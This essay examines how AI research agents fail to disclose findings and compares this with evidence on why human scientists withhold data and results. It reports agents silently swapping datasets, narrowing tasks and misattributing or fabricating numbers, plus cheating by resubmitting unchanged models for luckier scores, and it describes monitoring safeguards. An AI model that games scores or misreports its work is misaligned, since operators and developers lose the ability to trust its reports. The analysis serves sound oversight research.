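# Getting AI research agents to disclose what they discover: lessons from why scientists withhold findings

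## What AI research agents do and how findings can fail to be reported

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments or analyses and writes up the results with little human help. Engineers build one by connecting a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, to tools such as a code interpreter, a literature search or laboratory robots. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an agent as a model that has a goal and the means to pursue it, and that breaks the goal into steps, runs several in parallel and corrects some of its own errors. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the term "AI scientists" in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. Pennock (2026) rejects that term in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, and also argues that agents cannot be authors, because nobody can hold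 them morally responsible for what they contribute.

Responsibility therefore falls on people. The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent its task and receives its report. The developer is the company that trains the model behind the agent, and sometimes one company is both. Disclosure means reporting the findings to those entitled to know them, along with the failed attempts and how a person or program chose the reported result.

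Scientists have long had reasons to withhold findings, including competition, commercial interest and the work of writing up experiments that showed nothing. The issue arises again with agents because of how people read their work. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist interviewed by Google DeepMind, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing the experiments that agents ran overnight. A human analyst can answer questions about a report, but according to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026), readers of an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files. This matters less for mathematical proofs, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify a formal proof mechanically. Most experimental claims can't be checked this way, so the reader has to repeat the experiment, inspect the records or trust the report.

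### From task to report

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners, takes machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper, typically in several hours to a little over fifteen (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*).

After the operator names a subfield, the agent builds an archive of research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan of experiments. It searches the literature and discards ideas too close to published work. The agent has no findings to report at this stage, but its plan can be lost. Without a dated copy of the plan, a later reader cannot tell whether the paper tests what the agent set out to test.

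The system then runs experiments, which in its more autonomous version form a branching search. Each node is one experiment, for which the agent writes a plan and code, runs the code and plots the output. The system marks a node as "buggy" if the code crashes or if a second model, which inspects the plots, flags them as unclear or misleading. Of the nodes that pass, it develops those that a language model ranks highest, partly on their performance figures. The search has four stages: a feasibility test, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. At the end of each stage, an evaluator picks the most promising node as the starting point for the next.

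Findings can go unreported here without anybody deciding to hide them. A branch where the hypothesis fails tends to have worse results than one where it seems to hold, so the search abandons it and the finding stays in the files. The system partly offsets this with replication nodes, which repeat an experiment with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random parts of a training run) so that the paper can report a mean and a spread.

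Agents also change the experiment itself. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two open-source agents an invented classification task with ready-made datasets. In some runs, the agents used only part of the data, or used data they had generated themselves. In one case, the log (the time-ordered record of an agent's actions, code and outputs) included a reason for the switch, which was faster training or prototyping, but the finished paper did not mention the switch. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-up papers on fifteen open scientific problems. They found that agents also reduced the scope of their own tasks, so some of the planned work never produced a finding.

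After each experiment, The AI Scientist writes an entry in a kind of laboratory journal. It later uses these notes and its plots to fill in a conference paper template section by section. If the agent leaves a result out of its notes, that result is unlikely to appear in the paper, and a figure mislabeled in the notes may also be mislabeled in the paper.

People make the last selection. Yamada and colleagues picked the most promising outputs by hand at every stage and sent three manuscripts to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, choosing them for topic, working code and correct formatting. Reviewers gave one of the three an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. That paper reported a negative, or null, result, meaning that it did not show the effect the researchers looked for. The workshop specialised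 in such results, and the prompt to the system had described that theme. A null result can evidently get through every stage of selection when the operator and the workshop's organisers want one.

Lee and colleagues define an agent's full output as its paper, code and logs. Many readers receive only the paper. Most failures of disclosure are differences between the paper and the code or logs. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, 114 of 135 submissions failed an integrity check that includes comparing the paper with the code and logs.

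### Four failures in one small example

Suppose an operator asks an agent whether a new training method makes a small language model give fewer false answers. Without the method, the model answers 30% of the test questions falsely. The agent does twenty runs (a run is one execution of an experiment or analysis), changing only the random seed. In three runs, the rate falls to 24%, 25% and 26%. In the other seventeen it is about 31%, and the average over all twenty is 30%, a null result. On an easier set of practice questions, one of the runs has a rate of 19%.

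The agent could fully disclose the finding in two sentences, saying that the method made no difference on average over twenty runs and that the best single run reached 24%. Reporting can instead fail in four ways, the last of which has two forms.

| Failure | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Result withheld | The finding never reaches those entitled to it | The agent moves on to another method, and its report leaves out the twenty runs |
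| Result delayed | The finding reaches them late | The operator publishes the null result a year later, after two other groups have tried the same method |
| Selective reporting | Some results reach them and others do not, depending on how they came out | The report gives the run at 24% and omits the other nineteen |
| Misstatement by fabrication | The report contains a number or an experiment that never existed | The report gives 15%, a figure that appears in none of the agent's files |
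| Misstatement by misattribution | The report attaches a real number to the wrong experiment, metric or run | The report gives the 19% from the practice questions as the result on the full test |

Withholding, in the wider sense, means keeping back a result, data or materials, temporarily or permanently, and covers the first two rows. None of the failures requires intent to deceive. An agent that loses track of its files can produce the 19% as easily as one trying to make its results look good.

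The distinctions matter because a check that catches one failure can miss another. Searching the agent's files will expose the fabricated 15%, which appears nowhere in them, but not the misattributed 19%, which does appear. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that misattribution was the more common of the two in the agent-written papers they labelled by hand, and they conclude that a checker has to establish provenance, the recorded link from a reported number to the run that produced it. Even provenance is not enough to catch selective reporting, because the 24% is real and comes from the run that the report names, but the reader doesn't know how many other runs there were. If a result is withheld altogether, the report contains no number to check.

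### Three channels of disclosure

The obstacles to an agent reporting findings to its operator lie mostly in the system, in what the agent's training rewarded, how the operator worded the task and what was kept in the notes. The operator can address several of these, since it can usually read the logs, rewrite the task or add a second model as a monitor. Pennock also places the duty on the operator, arguing that scientists who use agents must oversee them, disclose accurately what the agents contributed and answer questions about the work.

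The next channel runs from the developer or operator to outsiders. Even if an agent is perfectly candid, the company can withhold what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an example from the developer's side. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to tell readers that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which puts them in a better position than readers of a selective report. Contracts,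 laws and journal rules might open this channel, but changes to the agent cannot.

Agents also report to one another. Those in the same organisation may share a store of results, and when a null result never gets there, other agents repeat the work. In the example, the next agent trains the same model twenty more times. Ownership is often the obstacle to sharing between organisations. Tomašev and colleagues observe that AI scientists lack safe and compliant frameworks for exchanging insights from sensitive or proprietary data, which limits their collaboration. They also expect agents from different institutions to need the same scarce laboratories and funds, and propose allocating these through markets and systems of credit. Such systems could reward agents for sharing or give them something to compete for.

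### The automated researchers at Anthropic

People already have reason to act on what agents report. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents at Anthropic to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to find a training method that reduces one of ten faults in a small open model, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

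Four agents first compiled a survey of the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each cycle an agent chose a method, described it, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and passed the trained model to a separate evaluator. For every benchmark the evaluator computed

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

which is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method had closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. Results went to a forum and a leaderboard that all five agents could read. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each condition only once and call the result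 suggestive, but it is some evidence that disclosure between agents has a measurable value.

The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them. One agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model usage, while the human researchers in the study received $150 an hour. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine agents did a combined 800 hours of research for about $18,000. At such prices, agents can easily produce more findings than the available people can read.

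Chen and colleagues therefore built three safeguards into the process, each resembling an established remedy in human science. The first was registration, which means recording a planned experiment and its outcome measure in a dated register before running it. Here each agent wrote a short paper without results, and the system froze the text before any score existed. The second was deposit, which means placing data, code or logs in an archive that others can inspect without asking the author. A snapshot of the code accompanied every result on the forum. The third was an audit, in which someone other than the author checks a report against the underlying records. A monitoring model compared each short paper with its code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run.

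The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten faults when tested on another benchmark that the agents never saw. A later scan of the agents' records, including their written reasoning, found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the methods from those 39 cases became a reported result. The scan worked partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and Anthropic acknowledges that future models might not.

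The study also shows how a qualification can disappear from one report to the next. The agents' best method beat the best human one on the seven faults for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and that picking the highest of many noisy scores biases the result upwards. They add that the humans had no chance to revise their ideas. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic repeats the point about revision and mentions more than 150 attempts on deception, but leaves out the warning about bias, so readers have to infer the bias from the number of attempts.

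In a further test on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic writes that it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. Whoever decides whether a model is fit for release would then depend on agents' reports. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes the danger that the research looks compelling but contains critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, so the developer fails to align the next model while believing that it has succeeded. The paper distinguishes this from a search that finds no solution, where the developer at least knows that it has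 failed. In the small example, a developer who saw only the run at 24% would adopt a method that does nothing.

Registration, deposit and audit developed in response to human motives. Scientists compete for priority, the credit for publishing a finding first, and companies guard results they can sell. Null results accumulate in what researchers call the file drawer, the finished studies that nobody wrote up or published. An agent has no career to advance and can draft a null result in minutes, but its operator and developer have rivals, and training that rewards high scores could push it towards the same omissions. Evidence is therefore needed on whether each human cause of withholding has a counterpart in agents. Whether each remedy would work on agents is a separate question, because a rule that scientists resist as paperwork may take an agent almost no effort to follow, and a rule that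 relies on fear for a reputation may not affect it.

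## How often scientists withhold data and results

Scientists grant most requests from colleagues, but many have had a request refused at some point. Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires that David Blumenthal, Eric Campbell and their colleagues mailed to American life scientists from the 1990s onwards. The rates they found range from under 10% to nearly 50%, depending on what the questions counted as withholding and whether respondents had made or received a request.

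### Delays and refusals in the life sciences

Blumenthal (1997) surveyed 3,394 life-science faculty at the 50 universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, and 2,167 (64%) replied. In the previous three years, 19.8% of respondents had delayed publication by more than six months at least once, and 8.9% had refused to share results with other university scientists. The figure for delays mixes commercial and academic motives, since it includes delays to apply for or negotiate a patent, protect a scientific lead, settle a dispute over ownership, or slow the spread of undesired results. Blumenthal concluded that withholding was not widespread, though it was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial faculty.

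The group's survey of 2000 went to 2,893 geneticists and other life scientists at 100 universities and drew 1,849 replies, again 64%. Among geneticists who had asked other academics for the information, data or materials behind published research, 47% had met at least one refusal in three years, though colleagues had refused only 10% of all such requests. Campbell and colleagues published these results in the medical journal JAMA in 2002, and Campbell and Bendavid summarised them in *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in the Genetics and the Life Sciences* (2003). Several papers use this survey, so their findings are not independent of one another.

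The 10% and 47% figures are compatible because a scientist usually makes several requests. If each request has an independent 10% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal in n requests is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 47% when n is 6. The 10% is therefore a better guide to how often requests fail, while the 47% better reflects how many scientists are affected. Of the geneticists, 28% said that refusals had left them unable to confirm published research. According to MIT Technology Review, 73% thought that withholding was slowing progress in their field.

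A wider definition of withholding produces higher rates. *Data withholding in genetics and the other life sciences* (2006) uses the same survey but counts 13 forms of withholding, some in conversations with colleagues about unpublished work and others in publishing. Over three years, 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld in at least one of these ways. Withholding in publishing was more common (35% of geneticists and 25% of the others) than withholding in conversation (23% and 12%). The paper concludes that withholding is common, whereas Blumenthal had concluded nine years earlier that it was not widespread. Much of that disagreement probably comes from the definitions, since Blumenthal's survey counted only refusals and delays of more than six months.

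Junior researchers are also refused access to other scientists' work. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, published in 2006, describes a survey of 1,077 second-year doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences at 50 American universities. Of these, 23.0% had been refused material connected with published research, and 20.6% had been refused material from unpublished research. Withholding had harmed the progress of their own research, according to 50.8%, and 48.5% said it had slowed discovery in their group. It had damaged relationships with other scientists for 45.0%, and 33.0% said it had made their education worse.

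The trainees judged the harm themselves, and some who reported it had not been refused anything personally. The two kinds of refusal affected at most 467 people, even if nobody met both, but 533 reported harm to their research. The others may have been thinking of refusals to colleagues in the same laboratory, or of withholding they noticed without asking for anything.

### Disclosure before publication

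Campbell and Bendavid surveyed 100 senior technology transfer officers, the university staff who handle patents and licences, and 79 replied. Nearly all of them (98.7%) agreed that academics should share data freely with other academics after publication, but only 30.5% thought they should do so before publication.

American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002) reports that in the 2000 survey, 91% of geneticists agreed at least somewhat that scientists should share results freely with all their peers, but 51% agreed that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority. About 30% had withheld unpublished results from other academics at least once in three years. Of those who had shared early, 52% said that it had led to collaborations and new publications, while 35% said that a rival had "scooped" them by publishing first.

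Disclosure before publication varies widely by discipline. Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018), in *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results*, surveyed 7,103 active faculty researchers in nine fields and found that most researchers in seven of the fields disclosed results before publication. According to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*, disclosure was most common among social scientists, mathematicians, biologists and agricultural researchers, at around 75%, compared with 67% for physical scientists, 55% for engineers and about 40% for computer scientists.

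Thursby and colleagues counted a researcher as having disclosed if they had released the results of even one study early. Only about 6% of researchers disclosed early ideas before they were sure that the results were valid. The study also found that fields differ in how often scientists hold back crucial results when they present their work in public.

Computer science is the field closest to most work on AI, so its low figure is relevant here, but it doesn't show that computer scientists withhold more in general. The trainee survey, which included a comparison group from computer science and chemical engineering, concluded that withholding was a more pressing problem in the life sciences. Researchers in a field can therefore share little before publication and still be fairly open afterwards.

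Thursby and colleagues also found that scientists disclosed results to get feedback, claim credit and attract collaborators, and in some fields to deter others from working on exactly the same problem. Early disclosure can thus be a way to compete for credit. In a statistical model, differences in researchers' beliefs about norms, competition and commercialisation were related to 70% of the variation in disclosure between fields. The model cannot show whether the beliefs or the behaviour came first, because people who work in a secretive field may come to believe that secrecy is normal.

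### The reasons scientists give

The survey of 2000 also gives the most useful ranking of reasons for withholding. The table combines answers reported by Campbell and Bendavid, from geneticists who had withheld material related to published work, and answers from American Scientist about unpublished results.

| Stated reason, in rough order | After publication | Before publication |
|---|---|---|
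| Effort of preparing the data or materials | 80% | More than two-thirds ("very" or "moderately" important) |
| Protecting a student's or junior colleague's ability to publish | 64% | 75% ("very important") |
| Protecting one's own ability to publish | 53% | 67% ("very important") |
| Honouring agreements with industry sponsors | | 21% ("very important") |
| Distrust, in the form of a belief that others would not reciprocate | | 28% ("very" or "moderately" important) |

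Effort is the main reason for withholding published work, but before publication, protecting papers matters at least as much. The order of the last two reasons is uncertain because the figure for distrust includes people who called it only moderately important. The figures for published work also come from a small group, since only 12% of the geneticists admitted refusing a request, or about 150 people if all 1,240 answered.

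Other evidence suggests that effort is a real obstacle to sharing and not just a polite excuse. *Data Sharing by Scientists* (Tenopir, Allard and colleagues, 2011), a survey of 1,329 scientists, more than a third of them in ecology and environmental science, also found that lack of time and money kept data from being available. According to *American Scientist*, researchers have to clean up unpublished data before sharing it, for reasons ranging from protecting patients to protecting priority. An agent could do much of that cleaning with little effort, which would weaken the main human reason for refusing requests.

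Respondents said they withheld work to protect a junior colleague's papers more often than to protect their own. Supervisors do have a duty to students whose careers depend on a first publication, but this is also the more flattering answer. The two motives are hard to separate when supervisor and student coauthor a paper.

Distrust appears to be stronger where outsiders could misread the data. Rathi, Strait and colleagues (2014), in *Predictors of clinical trial data sharing*, surveyed corresponding authors whose clinical trials had appeared in six leading medical journals, and 317 of 683 replied (46%). Although 88% thought that their community should promote data sharing, 65% were concerned that others might use repository data inappropriately, for instance in misleading secondary analyses. Some of these concerns came from experience and others were hypothetical. Distrust also varies with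 personality. Lab Manager's *Fear of Being Exploited Is Stagnating Our Progress in Science* describes studies of European and North American scientists in which people with a lasting fear of exploitation were more inclined to hide knowledge from colleagues.

Fear that someone will find errors is the hardest motive to rank, because it has no comparable percentage. Few people would want to give it as their reason, and a trialist who dreads a critical reanalysis can sincerely call it a risk of misuse, so some of the 65% may have had this fear. The opposite attitude also exists. In *What Drives Academic Data Sharing?*, Fecher, Friesike and Hebing (2015) reviewed 98 papers and listed improved quality among the benefits that researchers can get from sharing.

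### Predictors that hold up after adjustment

Another way to identify causes is to compare scientists who withhold with those who don't, adjusting statistically for other differences between them. Blumenthal reports the results as odds ratios, which divide one group's odds by another's. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Faculty who were commercialising their research had 3.15 times the odds of delaying publication (95% confidence interval 2.88 to 3.41). If 10% of other faculty delayed, that ratio would imply about 26% among similar faculty who were commercialising their research. The commercialising faculty also had 2.45 times the odds of refusing to share results.

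Simply having a research relationship with industry mattered much less. It raised the odds of delay by a factor of 1.34 and did not significantly predict refusal. American Scientist likewise found little sign that industry funding alone made geneticists secretive, and only slightly more secrecy among those who stood to gain personally. At professional conferences, 12% of geneticists without industry ties usually or always withheld unpublished information, compared with 15% of those with industry research funding and 19% of those with a personal financial stake.

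Competition is among the best-supported explanations for withholding, because the evidence comes from both scientists who request data or materials and scientists who receive such requests. Cohen and Walsh (2008), in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, modelled the two groups' answers separately. In both models, the more laboratories were competing to publish first, the less likely the holder was to share. Among scientists who had received requests, those with a history of commercial activity, more recent publications or more requests relative to their funding were also more likely to refuse. The result for requests relative to funding supports the idea that the effort of sharing is a real obstacle.

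Patents on the materials made no apparent difference to access. Cohen and Walsh's explanation is that enforcing a patent takes more effort than refusing to share. A patent holder has to discover the unauthorised use and perhaps go to court, whereas someone with the only copy of a cell line or dataset can just ignore a request.

In the 2006 paper on geneticists and other life scientists, withholding in conversation or in publication was associated with being male, having industry relationships, having a mentor who discouraged sharing and having had a bad experience with sharing. It was also associated with formal instruction in data sharing, and the paper concludes that the effects of such training "do not appear straightforward".

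Commercial activity is the most consistent predictor of withholding across these surveys, even though relatively few geneticists cited agreements with sponsors as a very important reason. These results are compatible because a scientist can withhold data to protect a start-up company without having any agreement with a sponsor. However, none of the models proves that commercial activity causes withholding. Entrepreneurial scientists may also hold more valuable materials, and the models can adjust only for differences that the surveys measured.

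### How far to trust self-reports

Scientists report being refused data far more often than they report refusing it. In the 2000 survey, 47% of the geneticists who made requests had been refused at least once, but only 12% of geneticists admitted to refusing a request. Among trainees, the corresponding figures for published research were 23.0% and 7.9%.

This gap alone doesn't prove that anyone gave a false answer, because a few laboratories with popular materials could refuse many people. But a rough calculation suggests that this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Faculty in the 2000 survey reported an average of 19.4 requests over three years. If they refused a tenth of these, they would average about two refusals each. The 12% who admitted refusing would each have had to refuse about 16 requests to account for all the refusals.

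Unanswered messages probably explain part of the difference, because the person who sent the request counts silence as a refusal and the person who ignored it may not remember refusing. Researchers can avoid this problem by requesting data themselves and counting what arrives. In one such test, *Mine, Yours, Ours?* found that 16.6% of published datasets on human genetic variation remained unavailable after repeated emails to the authors.

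People who withhold may also be less willing to answer a survey about it. If the 36% who did not answer Blumenthal's survey refused to share at twice the rate of respondents, the overall rate would rise from 8.9% to about 12%, which would not overturn the finding. The risk of this bias is much greater in the survey by Tenopir and colleagues, who spread their link through contacts and estimate that only about 9% of the people it reached responded.

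The samples also limit the conclusions. Most of these surveys cover life scientists at well-funded American universities, where biological materials can be expensive to copy and patents are common. Their percentages should not be applied to machine learning, where copying a dataset costs very little. However, the problem with self-report also affects any operator who asks a research agent whether it left anything out.

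### Whether rates have changed

Some evidence suggests that refusals became more frequent in the early 2000s. Cohen and Walsh report that the share of genomics researchers' requests that went unfulfilled rose from 10% in 1997–1999 to 18% (±3.7 points) in 2003–2004. But the two figures come from different surveys, and the earlier figure covers requests for information and data as well as materials. A request can also go unfulfilled without anyone refusing it.

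*Codifying Collegiality* (Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell, 2014) provides a better comparison. Its 2013 survey repeated many of the questions from 2000 with a sample chosen in the same way. The proportions of faculty who had refused a request, or had one refused, did not differ significantly between the two years. However, the average faculty member received fewer requests over three years, 10.8 compared with 19.4 in the earlier survey, and now also made 8.4 requests to data repositories. Researchers could get more of what they needed without asking a colleague, but those who still had to ask were not clearly less likely to be refused.

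The response rate fell from 64% to 41% between the surveys, so even this comparison could have missed a real increase if people who withhold had become less likely to reply.

More recent surveys sampled different populations from the American life scientists surveyed in 2000 and 2013. Tenopir, Rice and colleagues (2020), in *Data sharing, management, use, and reuse*, surveyed scientists worldwide, and Hamilton, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Cancer researchers' experiences with and perceptions of research data sharing*, surveyed cancer researchers. A difference in rates could therefore reflect who answered as easily as a change over time. *A Double-Edged Sword*, based on interviews with 23 American genetic researchers, identified the burden of sharing and limits set by industry as continuing problems, even though the federal government had expanded its data-sharing policies over the previous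 two decades.

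## Competition and the race to be first

The priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first, is the usual explanation for the link Cohen and Walsh found between competition and refusal to share. Writing about the rule in 1957, the sociologist Robert Merton traced scientists' concern for priority back at least to Galileo. In 1610 Galileo announced an observation of Saturn as an anagram, an example that Heesen (2017) takes from Merton in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*. The anagram let Galileo prove later that he had made the observation first, without revealing it to his rivals in the meantime.

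The priority rule traditionally gives no credit for coming second. Merton quoted the French scientist François Arago, who held that in a dispute over priority, "'about the same time' proves nothing." In 1994 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David suggested that credit might be so hard to divide because, once a result is public, a second team can't prove that it would have reached it without help.

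The priority rule encourages scientists to publish a finished result quickly, because a team that waits may lose the credit. Publishing a partial result earns some credit but also helps rivals towards the larger discovery. Strevens therefore argues in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* that the interests of scientists and society conflict before a discovery and coincide after it.

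The invention of the laser, as described in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* (Boyer, 2013), shows both effects. Schawlow and Townes had worked out the principle of the laser by the summer of 1958 but had not built one. They published the idea and applied for a patent. This secured their priority over Gould, who filed a similar application in March 1959 and failed. But their paper also started a race among American laboratories and gave competitors crucial help. Maiman won in May 1960 with the first working laser. If Schawlow and Townes had kept quiet, they might have built the first laser themselves, or they might have lost the patent to Gould.

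### A race in two steps

A simple model shows when a team gains by hiding a partial result. Two equally fast teams must solve two equally hard steps in order. The first team to publish step one gets c units of credit, and the first to publish step two gets 1 unit. Solving times are random and memoryless, so a team's chance of success in the coming week doesn't depend on how long it has been trying. The two teams are therefore always equally likely to be the next to succeed, even when they are on different steps.

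Suppose team A solves step one. If it shares the result, it collects c for certain, both teams start on step two, and A wins half the time. Its expected credit is

0.5 + c.

If A hides the result, it starts on step two while team B is still working on step one. Half the time A solves step two next, publishes both steps and gets 1 + c. The other half of the time B solves step one next, and A's prospects depend on what B does with it. If B publishes, B takes the c and A has an even chance of winning step two, so hiding is worth

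0.5(1 + c) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 + 0.5c.

If B hides its result too, whoever solves step two takes all the credit, so hiding is worth

0.5(1 + c) + 0.5 × 0.5(1 + c) = 0.75(1 + c).

A does better by sharing if c is above 0.5 when its rival publishes, but only if c is above 1 when its rival hides. Between these values, it might seem that either habit could sustain itself, with teams sharing where they expect others to and hiding where they expect others to hide.

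That conclusion is wrong because a rival that hides step one in this situation acts against its own interest. Team A already has step one, so B doesn't help A by publishing it. B expects 0.5 + c if it publishes and only 0.5(1 + c) if it doesn't.

In practice, B may not know that A has already solved step one. Each team then needs a single policy to follow when it solves the step, whether it is ahead or behind. The table gives a team's expected credit at the start of the race.

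| Team's policy | Rival shares | Rival hides |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.5 + 0.5c | 0.375 + 0.75c |
| Hide | 0.625 + 0.25c | 0.5 + 0.5c |

In both columns, sharing is better than hiding when c is above 0.5 and worse when c is below it. If c is 0.3, for example, a team facing a rival that shares expects 0.70 by hiding and 0.65 by sharing. If c is 0.8, a team facing a rival that hides expects 0.975 by sharing and 0.90 by hiding. *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (Heesen, 2017) proves the corresponding result for two teams of any speed. With equal teams, once c exceeds 0.5, the only equilibrium is for both to share. In an equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own policy.

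When two teams both hide their findings, they earn the same credit on average as when both share. But hiding delays the answer for everyone waiting for it, because the team that is behind keeps working on a problem its rival has already solved. If each step takes one team a year on average, the project takes an average of 12 months when both share and 15 months when both hide.

### Whether credit alone is enough

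Boyer found almost the same threshold in a turn-based model where each team has a probability p of solving its current step in any turn. A team should hide the first result if the second is worth more than (2 − p)/(1 − p) times as much. When research is hard, p is small and the threshold is close to 2. If the two steps earn equal credit but differ in difficulty, a team should hide the first result when the second step is more than about twice as easy.

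Data collection often fits that description, since a dataset can take years to gather and only weeks to analyse. For *How Do Scientists Define Openness?* (2016), Levin, Leonelli and colleagues interviewed 22 senior British researchers in systems biology, synthetic biology and bioinformatics, all chosen because they had some involvement in open science. Even among them, depositing data before publication was controversial, because researchers worried that another group would publish their findings first.

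Heesen extends the analysis to any number of teams and steps. Let cⱼ be the credit for step j and λᵢⱼ the speed at which team i works on it. Sharing every step immediately is the only equilibrium if, for every team and every earlier step j and later step k,

cⱼλᵢⱼ ≥ cₖλᵢₖ.

Heesen's Proportional Credit condition is met when a later step never earns more credit relative to its difficulty than an earlier one. The condition guarantees that teams share, but they may also share without it. In the two-step example, it requires c to be at least 1, although 0.5 is enough for equally fast teams to share.

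The stricter condition is useful when one team is faster than the other. If two teams face equally hard steps, Heesen's inequalities imply that a team should share only if c is at least its fraction of their combined speed. For a team three times as fast as its rival, c must be at least 0.75, and for one nine times as fast, at least 0.9. The fastest team has the most to gain from secrecy because it is the most likely to win the next step if it keeps its lead.

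Strevens doubts that credit can get scientists to share. In Heesen's reading, Strevens treats sharing before discovery as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all shared but each scientist gains by holding back. Scientists would then need a social contract, in effect a norm of sharing that they expect one another to follow. Heesen replies that publishing partial results is often in a scientist's own interest, so sharing can persist without such a contract.

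Part of this disagreement is about what scientists should share. Heesen's argument covers results large enough to publish. Strevens also includes raw data and details of methods, which seldom earn a publication. Heesen concedes that the priority rule gives no similar incentive to share these, and proposes giving credit for them too.

The models also differ on whether research can fail. In Heesen's game some team always finishes, so the total credit is fixed and one team's gain is another's loss. In Strevens's model the project may never succeed, and sharing improves the chance that somebody completes it. Heesen accepts that including the possibility of failure is arguably more realistic, and leaves open whether credit would still be enough to motivate sharing in a model with both failure and rewards for partial results.

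Heesen suggests a way to test whether sharing depends on a social contract or on credit. If it depends on a social contract, a scientist's direct competitors should complain most about withholding, because the breach is unfair to them. If it depends on credit, direct competitors benefit when a rival withholds a result that the rival would have done better to publish, so most complaints should come from scientists on neighbouring projects, who have to wait longer for an answer they could use.

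Whether scientists actually receive credit in proportion to the difficulty of their work matters more here than which explanation is right. Heesen admits that they tend to earn credit for the social value of their work, and that whoever puts the last piece in place may receive a large share. In such cases the credit model also predicts hiding, so both accounts allow for secrecy in a field that gives most of the credit for the final breakthrough and little for the steps leading to it.

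Teams in these models never give up, so the models leave out another reason for a leader to disclose its progress, which is to persuade a rival to quit. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* analyses this motive in a two-stage contest between firms. When the firms would compete only weakly in the product market, the leader discloses results that are promising enough but may keep very good ones secret. The leader also becomes more secretive the more disclosure helps the rival. Thursby and colleagues found that scientists in some fields reported a similar motive, disclosing early to deter others from working on the same problem.

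Early disclosure can also have drawbacks. *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* describes a field experiment in computational biology that compared disclosing intermediate solutions with disclosing only finished ones. Intermediate disclosure efficiently steered developers towards improving existing work, but there was a trade-off between this reuse and developers' incentives. Requiring teams to reveal every partial result may therefore weaken their incentive to produce them.

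### The cost of coming second

The models assume that the winner takes all the credit for a step. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how much of the credit the winner gets in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The field is unusually secretive because a structure is expensive to determine and easy for competitors to imitate afterwards.

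Lost races are normally hard to study because the losers often abandon their projects and publish nothing. Structural biologists leave a record even when they lose, because journals require them to upload each structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure hidden until release, usually two to six months later, when the paper is published. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year.

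Hill and Stein looked for races in which two or more teams had uploaded structures of the same or a very similar protein before any of them could see a rival's structure. The team whose structure was released first won the race. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of the 67,297 projects in their data. The teams in each race had essentially finished, so the loser would probably have published first if the rival had not existed.

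In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, both worked to determine the structure of a complex of two proteins. Leiden collected its experimental data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine uploaded its structure a week before Leiden did and released it two months before. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

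The average penalty for being scooped was moderate. Scooped projects were 2.6% less likely to be published, and scooped papers were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Scooped papers also received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the citations to the two papers combined. Most of the citation gap came from the journal, as it shrank to 4% after Hill and Stein adjusted for where the papers appeared.

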